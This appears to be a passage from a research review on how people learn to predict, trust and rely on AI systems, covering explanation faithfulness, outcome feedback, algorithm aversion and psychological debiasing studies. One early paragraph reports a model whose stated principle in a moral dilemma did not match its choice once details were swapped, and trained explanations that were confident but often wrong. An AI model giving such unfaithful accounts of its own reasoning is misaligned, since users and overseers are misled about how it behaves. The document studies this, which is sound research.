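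The most positive evidence for self-explanations comes entirely from AI predictors. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most asked for a prediction about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and the two cases in a pair differed in one or two details. Five other AI models predicted the answer to the second case from the answer to the first, with and without the explanation. The researchers measured what share of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

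$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of the errors, so the gain is about 33%. Explanations from all 18 models raised accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and removed 11% to 37% of the errors. The average gain varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

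Most of this benefit did not depend on a model explaining its own answer. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain was still about 88% to 95% as large. The explanations seem to show mainly how a capable model would weigh the facts of a case, and a little about the specific model being explained.

Explanations also misled every predictor at once in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, which again killed the men. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would stay on course.

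In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth compared different kinds of explanation. They asked three small language models two questions about the same passage, and had GPT-5-mini predict each model's second answer from its first. The table shows how much each kind of explanation increased the share of exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in percentage points |
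|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage | 10 to 17 |
| That sentence plus its most influential words | 8 to 9 |
| The model's justification after it answered | 3 to 4 |
| The influential text, rewritten by an AI to read more smoothly | 2 |
| The most influential words only | −1 to 1 |

Smoother writing did not make the explanations more useful, and isolated words barely helped. The large gain from step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret, because the reasoning can contain the answer to the second question. In one example, the second question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning had already noted that the passage did not mention it. Hase and Bansal prevented this kind of leak by withholding explanations. Hong and Roth argue that leaks cannot explain the whole gain,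 since training a smaller model on the reasoning also made it better at imitating the original model.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning may not hold for other tasks either. In Hong and Roth's January study, step-by-step reasoning and justifications given after the answer helped AI judges about equally. Hong and Roth call it an open question how closely such results match human understanding.

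The gains in these studies come from structured cases or questions about a given text. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) examines surprising behaviour on more varied prompts, many from real conversations. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in one of 30. An AI agent ran many such experiments to find which changes to a prompt altered a model's behaviour.

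Karvonen and colleagues then asked two models to explain their own surprising behaviour, and gave the explanations to five AI simulators, which had to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. The models' ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions. The researchers next trained the models to give explanations based on the results of earlier experiments. These explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate.

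The trained explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. The strong simulators could already predict well from the conversation alone, so they had more accuracy to lose by relying on these explanations than weak simulators did. The same explanation might therefore help a beginner and mislead an expert, but this is a guess, because nobody has tested these explanations on people.

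## Experiments on outcome feedback

Outcome feedback lets users learn about an AI from its results, and it often changes how much they rely on it. But users can learn little about an AI's accuracy from a handful of results, and even less about where it fails.

### Feedback compared with explanations

Ahn and colleagues ran their speed-dating experiment twice, with 800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk and 711 from Prolific. Participants first made their estimates alone for 12 couples, based on facts such as how the two people had rated each other's attractiveness and intelligence. They then saw the AI's estimate for each couple and could revise their own. The AI classified about 79% of new couples correctly and was on average more accurate than the participants.

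About a third of the participants saw only the AI's estimate. Another third also saw which facts mattered most to the AI in general, and the rest saw which facts had mattered most for that couple. Half of each group also got outcome feedback after each revised estimate. The table gives each effect in standard deviations, calculated as the midpoint of its published 95% confidence interval. Effects whose intervals exclude zero are in bold.

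| Information added | Weight of advice, first experiment | Weight of advice, second | Error, first experiment | Error, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | **+0.30** | **+0.27** | **−0.16** | −0.05 |
| General explanation | **+0.15** | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Explanation for the couple | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Feedback made people follow the AI more in both experiments, while explanations had smaller and less reliable effects. The intervals for feedback and explanations overlap, so the evidence that feedback works is stronger than the evidence that it works better than explanations. Combining the two had no detectable extra benefit.

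Accuracy improved less than reliance did, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to extreme reactions. With feedback, people moved past the AI's estimate in 21.3% of cases, compared with 8.5% without it, and moved away from the estimate in 6.6% of cases, compared with 3.2%. Moving away was associated with larger errors, but moving past the estimate was not always harmful. In the researchers' own regression, errors kept shrinking until people had moved about twice the distance between their initial estimate and the AI's.

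This is partly because they measured error as the distance between a participant's estimate and the outcome, counting a second date as 100% and no second date as 0%. Suppose the AI's estimate is 75% and three out of four such couples do meet again. A participant who also estimates 75% is off by 25 points for three couples and by 75 points for the fourth, an average of 37.5. A participant who overshoots to 100% is right about three couples and off by 100 points for the fourth, an average of 25. Overshooting lowers the average error even though 75% is the better estimate.

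Squared error does not reward overshooting, and in the same example it rises from 0.19 to 0.25. Feedback had no detectable effect on squared error in either experiment, so the improvement in the first one may reflect more extreme estimates rather than more accurate ones. Squared error also determined participants' bonuses, so there is no sign that feedback earned them more money.

Feedback also made people react to individual cases of bad advice. When following the AI had made an estimate worse, participants with feedback gave its advice less weight for the next couple, and their next error tended to be larger. Participants without feedback did not react this way, since they could not know that the advice had made their estimate worse.

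### Why single outcomes teach slowly

One disappointment is weak evidence about an AI, and so are 15 results. An AI that is 80% accurate gets 12 of 15 cases right on average, and one that is 90% accurate gets 13.5. For the less accurate AI, the standard deviation of that count is

$$\sqrt{np(1-p)} = \sqrt{15 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 1.5$$

where $n$ is the number of cases and $p$ the AI's accuracy. Chance therefore moves the count by about as much as the difference the user is trying to detect. The 80% AI gets 13 or more right 40% of the time, and the 90% AI gets 12 or fewer right 18% of the time. A user would need about 130 cases to identify either AI correctly 95% of the time.

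A user trying to tell whether an AI is right 90% or 80% of the time learns more from a wrong answer than from a right one. A right answer is 1.125 times (0.9/0.8) as likely to come from the 90% AI, while a wrong answer is twice as likely to come from the 80% AI. One mistake therefore offsets about six right answers, so it can be reasonable to lose confidence faster than one gains it. But a user who starts out thinking the two equally likely and sees 12 right answers and 3 wrong ones should still think there is a 34% chance that this is the 90% AI.

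Probability estimates are even harder to judge from single outcomes. If an AI gives a couple a 70% chance of a second date and they don't have one, the estimate could still be right, because 30% of such couples would be expected not to have one.

Users need more cases to learn where an AI fails than to learn how often it fails. If 15 cases are spread evenly over five kinds, the user sees three of each. An AI that is right half the time on one kind will get all three right 12.5% of the time, so the user may miss a serious weakness. An AI that is right 90% of the time on another kind will make at least one mistake in three cases 27% of the time, so the user may overestimate how often it fails on that kind. For this reason, psychologists distinguish outcome feedback from feedback about which features of a case should guide a judgement.

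Large differences in accuracy are easier to learn from results than small ones. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience*, asked people to forecast in each of 40 rounds whether a share price would rise or fall. Participants could use an algorithm with a 70% success rate and got feedback after every round. The algorithm would get about 28 of 40 forecasts right, compared with 20 for coin-tossing, and that gap is more than twice the standard deviation of coin-tossing scores. According to the published version of the study, participants became better at judging their own ability and used the algorithm more often.

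In a different share-price experiment, reported in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao let people set their own final forecast after seeing an algorithm's. Participants with little experience of the task relied about equally on algorithms that performed well and ones that performed badly.

### Reactions to visible errors

Seeing an AI's results can make people abandon it even when it performs better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed this in five studies with statistical models. In three, people used applications to predict how well business school students had done. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers.

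Participants chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's (in most of the studies, their own) would determine their bonus. They had to rely entirely on one or the other. Before choosing, some saw the results of 10 or 15 forecasts by the model, the person or both, while others saw no results.

The largest study had 1,036 participants and used the airline task. *Reproducing the original findings* re-analyzes its data, confirms the main result, and reports how many people in each group chose the model.

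| Results seen before choosing | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own only | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's only | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 106 of 255 (42%) |

People who saw both sets of results had good reason to choose the model. In those forecasts, the model was off by an average of 4.4 ranks and the participants by 8.3. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results had seen the model do better.

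Losing some confidence in the model may have been reasonable. In the business school task, participants read that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model. In the first study, a forecast earned a dollar if it fell within 5 percentiles of the truth, and the model would have earned an average of $1.78 out of a possible $10. Anyone who had expected the model to be nearly always right needed to expect less.

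Participants misjudged how the model compared with themselves. Betting on themselves would have earned them only $1.38, yet those who had seen both sets of results rated their confidence in the model at 2.63 out of 5 and in themselves at 2.66. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a person's errors reliably lowered confidence in the person in only one. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the person bet on the person.

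In the first airline study, of 410 participants, the effect was not statistically significant among those who had seen the model do better (p = 0.11). Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger study partly because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. In later experiments, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* found that the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error shrank or the human forecaster's grew.

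Feedback lowered use of the model in these studies but raised reliance on the AI in Ahn and colleagues' experiments. This may be partly because Ahn and colleagues' participants could move partway towards the AI's answer, while Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to accept or reject the model completely. People's prior expectations probably matter too, since someone who expected near perfection will be disappointed by results that would impress someone who expected little.

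The term "algorithm aversion" now covers several different findings. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that people often prefer advice from algorithms to advice from other people. They point out that Dietvorst and colleagues' paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, but others have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. Antoniou (2025) had people evaluate answers to economic questions in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* and found no general preference for human answers.

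*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) uses the term for rejecting correct advice, which 45.1% of its general public sample and 44.4% of its sample from the US military academy at West Point did. People may reject correct advice simply because they are sure of their own answer, so these figures do not show how people respond to an AI's mistakes.

### Judging an AI by whether it agrees

Users often learn the outcome late or not at all. A college cannot find out how well a rejected applicant would have done, and the result of a long-term investment is known only years after the advice. Without this feedback, people tend to judge an AI by whether it agrees with them.

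In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) had 301 people make 30 speed-dating predictions with a model's help, without ever learning whether the model was right. A pilot study had identified 20 questions that most people answered confidently and in the same way. Lu and Yin set the model to agree with the majority on 40%, 70% or 100% of these questions, depending on the group. In every group, the model was right on 14 of the 20.

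All participants saw the same last ten questions and the same model answers to them. Participants whose model had always agreed with the majority switched to its answers more often than those whose model had agreed least (Cohen's d = 0.49), and they also thought it was more accurate. Greater agreement raised reliance even on questions where the model was wrong.

This meant people relied least on the model that could have helped them most. The majority was wrong on 6 of the 20 confident questions. The model that always agreed made the same six mistakes, while the one that agreed least was right on all six.

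Agreement is not always a bad guide. If a person is right with probability $h$ and a model with probability $a$, and their errors are independent, they will agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

$$P(\text{agree}) = ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

A person who is right 95% of the time will agree with a 60% accurate model on 59% of questions and with a 90% accurate one on 86%. For a person who is right 60% of the time, the figures are 52% and 58%. An expert can therefore learn a lot about a model from how often they agree, while a novice can learn very little. Even an expert will be misled if the model has picked up the expert's own mistakes.

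In a second experiment, Lu and Yin had 466 people answer 20 questions and then told them that the model had got either 50% or 80% of those questions right. The model had also agreed with the majority on either 50% or 80% of the questions. Participants who were told 80% relied on the model more, and how often it had agreed with them no longer had a detectable overall effect on reliance.

When the model was 80% accurate, people seemed to rely on it more if it had often disagreed with them, though this difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that these people may have begun to doubt themselves. That doubt would have been justified, because if the model made only four mistakes on 20 yes-or-no questions, someone who disagreed with it on 10 could have answered at most 14 correctly, compared with the model's 16.

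A third experiment gave no accuracy figures and varied how confident people were on the questions where they agreed or disagreed with the model. People relied on the model less after disagreeing with it on questions they felt sure about, but only if they had also felt sure on the questions where they agreed. This result is less certain because the researchers had to leave out about a quarter of the 402 participants to make the groups comparable.

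### Using AI without clear feedback

People can also use an AI repeatedly without learning whether it helps, because they never see what would have happened without it. Someone who asks a chatbot to correct a sentence may notice how long the correction takes, but not how long they would have needed alone.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined such misjudgements in three studies with a total of 2,691 US participants. The 24 tasks each took less than five minutes and included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you message. Participants who used AI typed prompts into a GPT-4o chat window on the same page.

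In the second study, 600 people predicted how long the tasks would take. Another 1,001 people were randomly assigned to do the tasks alone or with the AI, while a hidden timer ran.

| Time per task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Saved by using AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but expected the AI to be twice as fast as it was. The actual time saving was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier version of each task, using the AI took 10 seconds longer than working alone. Writing the prompt took 48.7 seconds on average, more than half the total time, so a faster model would not remove most of the delay. People expected much less from another person's help, predicting that it would save only about 11 seconds.

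The AI did save some effort. On a 7-point scale, people who used it rated their mental effort at 1.74, compared with 2.36 for people working alone. The saving of 0.62 points was smaller than the 0.90 people had predicted, but someone who cares more about saving effort than time could still reasonably use the AI. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a related experiment with 1,237 participants, also found that people wrongly expected AI to save time but felt the work took less effort with it.

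Yu and colleagues also found that participants who could choose whether to use AI used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group said they would prefer to use it on 33%. However, stating a preference is not quite the same as predicting one's own use, and those who could choose may have tried the AI because the chat window was directly below the answer box.

Doing two tasks with AI did not correct the belief that AI saves time. In the third study, 592 people started by doing two tasks with AI, doing two tasks alone, or filling in a personality questionnaire. They then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The group that started with AI also agreed less strongly that working alone was faster, although participants overall still agreed that it was.

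Habit could explain the higher use, and people may have adjusted their beliefs afterwards to justify their choices. The study covers only a few minutes of use. It does show that using a tool does not automatically provide feedback on its benefits. Participants did not see their times, so the study does not show whether seeing how long the same kind of task took with and without AI would have corrected their beliefs.

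### Feedback on the AI's choices

For decisions with no right answer, such as donations, users can get only choice feedback, which shows what the AI chose. If the AI is fairly consistent, users should learn faster from this than from outcome feedback. A user who predicts that the AI will donate 32 tokens and sees it donate 49 immediately learns the size and direction of the error.

If the AI's gifts have a standard deviation of 10 tokens, the average of four gifts has a standard error of 5 tokens. A user would need 64 results to estimate the accuracy of an 80% accurate AI with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

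Three experiments come close to testing choice feedback on decisions with no right answer. Participants in Chandrasekaran and colleagues' experiment learned from seeing a program's outputs, while those in Arora and colleagues' experiment apparently learned little, but both experiments used questions with right answers. The experiment by He and colleagues used decisions with no right answer but gave no feedback until the end.

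In repeated games against an AI, players see its choice after every round, but their own moves are a poor measure of what they expect it to do. Someone may defect in the prisoner's dilemma because they expect the AI to defect, or because they do not mind exploiting a machine. The AI may also respond to the player's earlier moves, so its behaviour can change while the player is learning to predict it. To measure learning, researchers would need to ask players for a prediction before each round.

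In Nicholas Carlini's GPT-4 forecasting game, an online quiz, players estimate how likely the model is to answer a question correctly and then see how it did. This is outcome feedback, but the score measures how well players predict the model instead of how much they rely on it. To test whether players learn, a researcher could withhold the results from a random half of them and compare the two groups' forecasts on later questions. The same design would work for predicting how much an AI donates, with half of the players seeing the amount it gave.

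## Debiasing studies from psychology

For about fifty years, psychologists have tested whether warnings, explanations, feedback and training can correct errors of judgement. One such error, expecting other people to make the same choices as oneself, closely resembles self-projection onto AI.

In a chapter called *Debiasing* (1982), Baruch Fischhoff compares attempts to remove a bias to destructive testing in engineering, where pushing a design until it breaks shows when it can be trusted. He proposed four remedies, each more demanding than the one before:

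1. Warn people that they may be biased.
2. Tell them in which direction the bias shifts their judgements.
3. Give them feedback on their own judgements.
4. Train them at length, with feedback, coaching and strategies for avoiding the bias.

A notice that "AI can make mistakes" is among the mildest remedies, and early evidence suggested that such warnings do little. In eight experiments on confidence in *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978), participants were almost uniformly overconfident, even after being warned that the tasks were difficult.

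### The false consensus effect

In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that said "Repent". Those who agreed estimated that 63.5% of their peers would agree, while those who refused estimated 23.3%.

This gap does not prove that anyone reasoned badly. The psychologist Robyn Dawes pointed out in 1989 that a person's own choice is a sample of one from the population, and so is real evidence about what others will do. If every possible share of agreement is equally likely at the start, and $k$ out of $n$ observed people agree, the best estimate of the share is

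$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Someone who knows only their own choice should therefore estimate that 67% of people would agree if they agreed themselves, and 33% if they refused. Sound reasoning of this kind could explain most of the 40-point gap in the sandwich board study. The effect is false only if people give their own choice more weight than a randomly chosen person's.

Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, tested whether explanation and feedback remove the unjustified part of the consensus effect. They showed 122 students 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry". The students said whether they agreed with each statement and later estimated what percentage of adults would agree. Before estimating, some read that people tend to give high estimates for statements they agree with and low ones for the rest, and were told to try to be accurate. Some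 saw the true percentage after every estimate. Others got both the explanation and the feedback, or neither.

To measure the bias, the researchers calculated for each student the correlation between agreeing with a statement and overestimating how many others agree with it:

$$\text{bias} = \text{corr}\,(\hat p_j - p_j,\; e_j)$$

Here $\hat p_j$ is the student's estimate for statement $j$, $p_j$ is the true percentage, and $e_j$ is 1 if the student agrees and 0 otherwise. A positive value means the student overestimates agreement more for statements they endorse.

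| Help | Gap between estimates of those who agreed and disagreed | Bias (correlation) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 points | 0.12 | 22.4 points |
| Explanation | 12.0 | 0.15 | 22.5 |
| Feedback | 10.9 | 0.16 | 18.3 |
| Both | 9.1 | 0.22 | 19.3 |

Neither kind of help significantly reduced the gap or the correlation. Feedback did cut the average error by about 4 points, because students learned that their estimates were too extreme. Estimates can therefore become more accurate on average while people continue to project.

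Krueger and Clement call the bias "ineradicable" in their subtitle, but these results don't support a claim that strong. The gap was smallest among students who got both kinds of help, and with about 30 students per condition, the experiment could have missed a real reduction. The correlation is also a poor measure of partial improvement, because it can stay the same when all of a student's estimates become less extreme.

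Their other experiments gave students information about the statement or choice they were judging. In one, 97 students estimated how many people would agree that criticism hurts them terribly, then saw the answer of another student, supposedly drawn at random. The final estimates of students who agreed with the statement were 21 points higher than those of students who disagreed. The other student's answer made a difference of less than 10 points. Students also expected the other person to project about as much as they did themselves. They evidently understood the bias but did not apply that understanding to their own estimates.

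In another experiment, 222 students imagined the sandwich board study and read about one, then three, then 20 of its participants, all of whom had agreed to wear the board. At first, students who would have agreed themselves gave estimates of how many people would agree that were about 20 points higher than those of students who would have refused. The gap was still 15 points after they read about the 20 participants, although adding their own choice to a sample of 20 should change an estimate by less than 5 points.

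### When people see how others chose

The economists Engelmann and Strobel (2001) got the opposite result in *The False Consensus Effect Disappears*. They had groups of 16 people make simple choices, such as whether to take their payment immediately or wait a month for 10% more, and paid them for accurate estimates of what others had chosen. In half the rounds, participants saw the choices of four others, picked at random, before estimating those of the remaining 11. In these rounds, they gave their own choice less weight than the choices they were shown.

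*The False Consensus Effect* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) describes a later experiment with 128 students that made the same kind of information harder to use. Each student started with 10 euros and belonged to an anonymous group of four. Any member could call for a lottery, which took 2 euros from each member and gave 10 euros to one of them at random. Students then estimated how many of the 12 people in the other three groups had called for a lottery, and an exact answer earned 15 euros.

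Some students were told how many people in their group had chosen the lottery. Others saw only their final earnings, from which they could work out the same number. For instance, a student who chose the lottery and finished with 16 euros must have paid for two lotteries and won one, so exactly one other member had chosen it.

Once students know how all four members chose, they all have the same information, so if they treat their own choice like anyone else's, those who chose the lottery should on average give the same estimates as those who did not. Among students who were told the number, nine groups included both students who had chosen the lottery and students who had not. In seven of these mixed groups, those who had chosen the lottery gave lower estimates than the rest, the reverse of projection. Among students who had to work the number out, those who had chosen the lottery gave higher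 estimates in all ten mixed groups, and in six of them the difference was more than 3 people out of 12.

The students who saw only their payoff seem to have overlooked what they could infer from it. They spent less time on their estimates than the students who were told the number (59 seconds compared with 77), although those who were told also had more to read. Of the 11 who mentioned using their group's choices, ten had worked out the number correctly.

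Another 32 students first guessed how many of the other three members of their group had chosen the lottery, and these guesses showed clear projection. They then saw the true number and estimated the choices of the other 12 people. All 21 whose first guess had been wrong adjusted in the right direction, so stating a projected guess did not make them cling to it.

But removing the projection did not make the estimates more accurate. Students who were told the number were off by an average of 3.1 people, compared with 2.7 for those who had to infer it. Engelmann and Strobel suggest that students gave the information too much weight. Someone who stops projecting can still overreact to a sample of only three other people.

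Engelmann and Strobel's findings conflict with Krueger and Clement's partly because the two studies gave people different information. In Krueger and Clement's personality study, the feedback was about statements other than the one being predicted, and knowing that 62% of people like poetry doesn't help anyone estimate how many are afraid of spiders. Engelmann and Strobel gave people information about the choice they were predicting.

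This does not explain the sandwich board result, where students also had information about the choice they were predicting. But those students were imagining a study at another university, earned nothing for accuracy, and may have doubted that 20 people in a row would agree to such an odd request. Engelmann and Strobel's participants were playing for money with people in the same session. Money alone does not remove the effect, since the students who saw only their payoff could also earn 15 euros. An article published by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, also concludes that large rewards for accuracy do not seem to eliminate it. People probably stop projecting when they have a credible figure for the choice they are predicting, but rely on their own choice when they have to infer that figure.

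### Why outcomes teach poorly

Psychologists often study feedback with tasks in which several cues predict an outcome imperfectly, such as statistics that predict how many games a baseball team will win. They score people by achievement, the correlation between predictions and outcomes. If whatever the cues fail to explain in the predictions is unrelated to whatever they fail to explain in the outcomes, achievement is

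$$r_a = G \times R_e \times R_s$$

where $R_e$ is how well the cues can predict the outcome, $R_s$ is how consistently the person uses the cues, and $G$ is how closely the person's weighting of the cues matches the best one. A person who weights the cues perfectly ($G = 1$) and uses them consistently ($R_s = 0.9$) will achieve only 0.54 if the outcome is noisy ($R_e = 0.6$).

Outcome feedback shows that a prediction missed, but not why. Suppose a team with excellent pitching wins fewer games than expected because of injuries. Someone who sees only the number of wins may conclude that pitching matters less than they thought. If they change the weight they give each factor after every miss, they become less consistent and may move away from the best weighting. Participants in Ahn and colleagues' speed-dating experiment who gave an AI less weight after one misleading estimate reacted in much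 the same way.

Cognitive feedback describes relationships instead of individual results. In a 1989 review, Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor divided it into task information (how the cues relate to the outcome), cognitive information (how the person has been using the cues) and functional validity information (how well the person's judgements match the task).

In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) tested these components on 133 students who predicted baseball wins, returned a week later for feedback, and then repeated the task. Every group that received task information made better predictions than the group without feedback. Cognitive information alone did not help, and adding it to task information did not improve predictions further, with or without functional validity information. The groups did not differ in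 how understandable and helpful they rated the feedback, so the researchers could not have used these ratings to tell which kind worked.

Even without noise, people learn poorly from outcomes when several cues change at once, because they have to work out the effect of each cue. Adelman (1981) found that people did better with cognitive feedback than with outcome feedback even when the cues predicted the outcome perfectly, as long as the task's wording gave no hint of how the cues and the outcome were related.

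Feedback can also do harm. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 results from many kinds of task. Feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse.

### Training that carries over to new problems

General training in reasoning is worth the effort only if people apply it to problems that look different from the ones they practised on. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught people the law of large numbers, the rule that large samples are more reliable than small ones. Brief laboratory lessons made people reason statistically more often and better about everyday problems.

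Fong and Nisbett (1991) then taught the rule with examples from one domain and tested people on problems from either that domain or another. People tested immediately did as well in the new domain as in the familiar one. After two weeks, performance in the new domain had declined but was still better than that of untrained people.

Ploger and Wilson (1991), in *Statistical Reasoning*, accepted that the training had a statistically significant effect but pointed out that most of the students still did not apply it to the test problems. For example, a lesson could double the share of people who use a rule, from 20% to 40%, and most people would still not use it.

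In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) compared a half-hour video with a computer game that took about an hour. Both defined several biases and suggested ways to avoid them. The game also led players to make biased decisions, showed them how biased they had been, and gave them practice questions with immediate feedback.

The second of their two experiments covered projection onto other people and two other biases. Of the 238 people who completed the laboratory session, 192 took another test 12 weeks later. The game reduced projection by 1.11 standard deviations immediately and 0.54 after 12 weeks. The video reduced it by 0.49 and 0.14.

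These numbers look far better than Krueger and Clement's, but there was no untrained group, so part of the improvement could come from taking similar tests repeatedly. The random assignment supports only the comparison between the game and the video. Less projection also does not necessarily mean better predictions. The estimates of Krueger and Clement's students correlated only slightly with true agreement, and that correlation would have disappeared if the students had ignored their own answers entirely.

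In both experiments, the video was better than the game at teaching people to recognise biases and tell them apart, at least at first. In the second, scores on a test of this knowledge rose to 74 out of 100 after the video and 63 after the game. But the game did more to reduce most of the biases themselves, so people can learn to recognise an error without learning to avoid it.

Morewedge and colleagues also checked whether training carried over to kinds of problem the game had not taught. Their first experiment tested six forms of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes, and the game covered three of them. Eight weeks later, players' bias on the three untaught forms was still 0.65 standard deviations lower than before.

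### A test that students did not expect

All these participants knew they were being tested on their reasoning. Sceptics, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, doubted that training would help when nothing reminded people of the bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested this in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. Their participants were students at a Paris business school who had signed up to play the game from Morewedge and colleagues' first experiment.

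In one of their ordinary courses, the students received an unannounced case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They had to decide whether a car racing team should race despite a risk of engine failure. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the temperatures of races without a failure. Students who compared the two could see that an engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold weather. A student who was already inclined to race might look only at the first graph, which seemed inconclusive.

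Among the 290 students in the analysis, 58.8% of those who had already played the game chose to race, compared with 72.2% of those who had not. This is a relative reduction of 19%, although one published version of the abstract gives it as 29%. The effect was not detectably weaker among students who had played the game at least 43 days earlier.

Students chose their own sessions, so the groups were not random, and those who played before the case also scored higher on a test of reflective thinking. The difference in decisions remained after the researchers adjusted for these scores and for grades. It also appeared among the 94 students who played within three days of the case, who were probably more alike. This is good evidence of transfer, but most of the trained students still made the wrong decision.

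Debiasing training may not produce far transfer, the use of learning in situations very unlike the original one. Morewedge and colleagues cite three reviews (Reeves and Weisberg, 1994; Barnett and Ceci, 2002; Willingham, 2008) for the conclusion that people often fail to apply training in an unfamiliar domain because they do not recognise that the new problem has the same structure. Expertise also offers little protection against bias. Doctors, like patients, change their preferred treatment when the same figures are presented as survival rates instead of death rates, and philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as other academics.

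Barnett and Ceci argue that researchers disagree about far transfer partly because they mean different things by "far". A new problem can differ from the training in its subject, place, time, purpose, social setting or format. Students received the racing case up to seven weeks after the game, in a different room and with a new subject and format. But they were still solving an exercise at the same school, so the study does not show how they would make decisions in a job.

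### Calibration training

Training can also target confidence directly. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 training sessions. In each session, people made 200 judgements of how likely they were to be right, then received detailed feedback. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern.

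Such rapid improvement may mean that people learned a simple adjustment. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein suggest that the few successful remedies for overconfidence may have taught people how to change their stated confidence without giving them a better sense of what they knew. Like a blanket warning about AI, such an adjustment can improve calibration without making people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the next set of questions is easier, the same adjustment can make people underconfident.

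The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a guide for practitioners, is more optimistic. It describes calibration as trainable through habit, feedback and repetition, and gives weather forecasters and bridge players as examples. Both groups get regular feedback on their judgements. However, Morewedge and colleagues note that weather forecasters are well calibrated about the chance of rain but overconfident about general knowledge. Their calibration seems limited to a task they have practised for years.

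### Biased reasoning and missing facts

Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) describe debiasing methods that range from presenting existing information better to teaching people new thinking strategies. Both approaches work best when people already have the facts they need. The students in the racing case had both graphs and only needed to compare them. A user who wonders how many tokens GPT-4o will give to a stranger cannot find out by reasoning more carefully.

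Teaching users about projection is therefore less useful than it sounds. A user who would give 27 tokens may learn that people expect AI to be too much like themselves, but they can't tell whether to raise or lower their guess unless they also know what the AI does.

Projecting onto an AI is also less justified than projecting onto other people, because a person's own choice is a sample of what people choose, not of what the AI chooses. Once users know what an AI does in a particular decision, they have little reason to consider what they would do themselves. Engelmann and Strobel's results suggest that people will readily use a figure for what others do when it is in front of them. Projection returned when students had to infer the figure, which also fits He and colleagues' finding that people project onto an AI when they extrapolate to a new decision.

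The research on cognitive feedback offers a closer parallel. Behaviour descriptions resemble task information, because they tell users which features of a case are associated with errors. Telling users how often they accept an AI's answers resembles cognitive information, which did not improve the baseball predictions. If the parallel holds, developers should focus on describing the AI. But baseball statistics are a few numbers with stable meanings, while the cases on which an AI fails may share no feature that a user can see.

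Facts about the AI are not enough for people who misjudge their own ability. In *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005), participants used five cues to judge whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide. They could also consult a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did. They performed worse than the equation and were highly overconfident.

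## Studies of transfer to new tasks and new models

Users rarely stay with the cases they learned about. Someone who knows how an AI handles one job will give it another, or find that the developer has replaced the model. Researchers can test in four ways whether earlier lessons still help:

1. New cases of the same kind: after learning where an AI misidentifies birds, people predict its answers for other photographs of birds.
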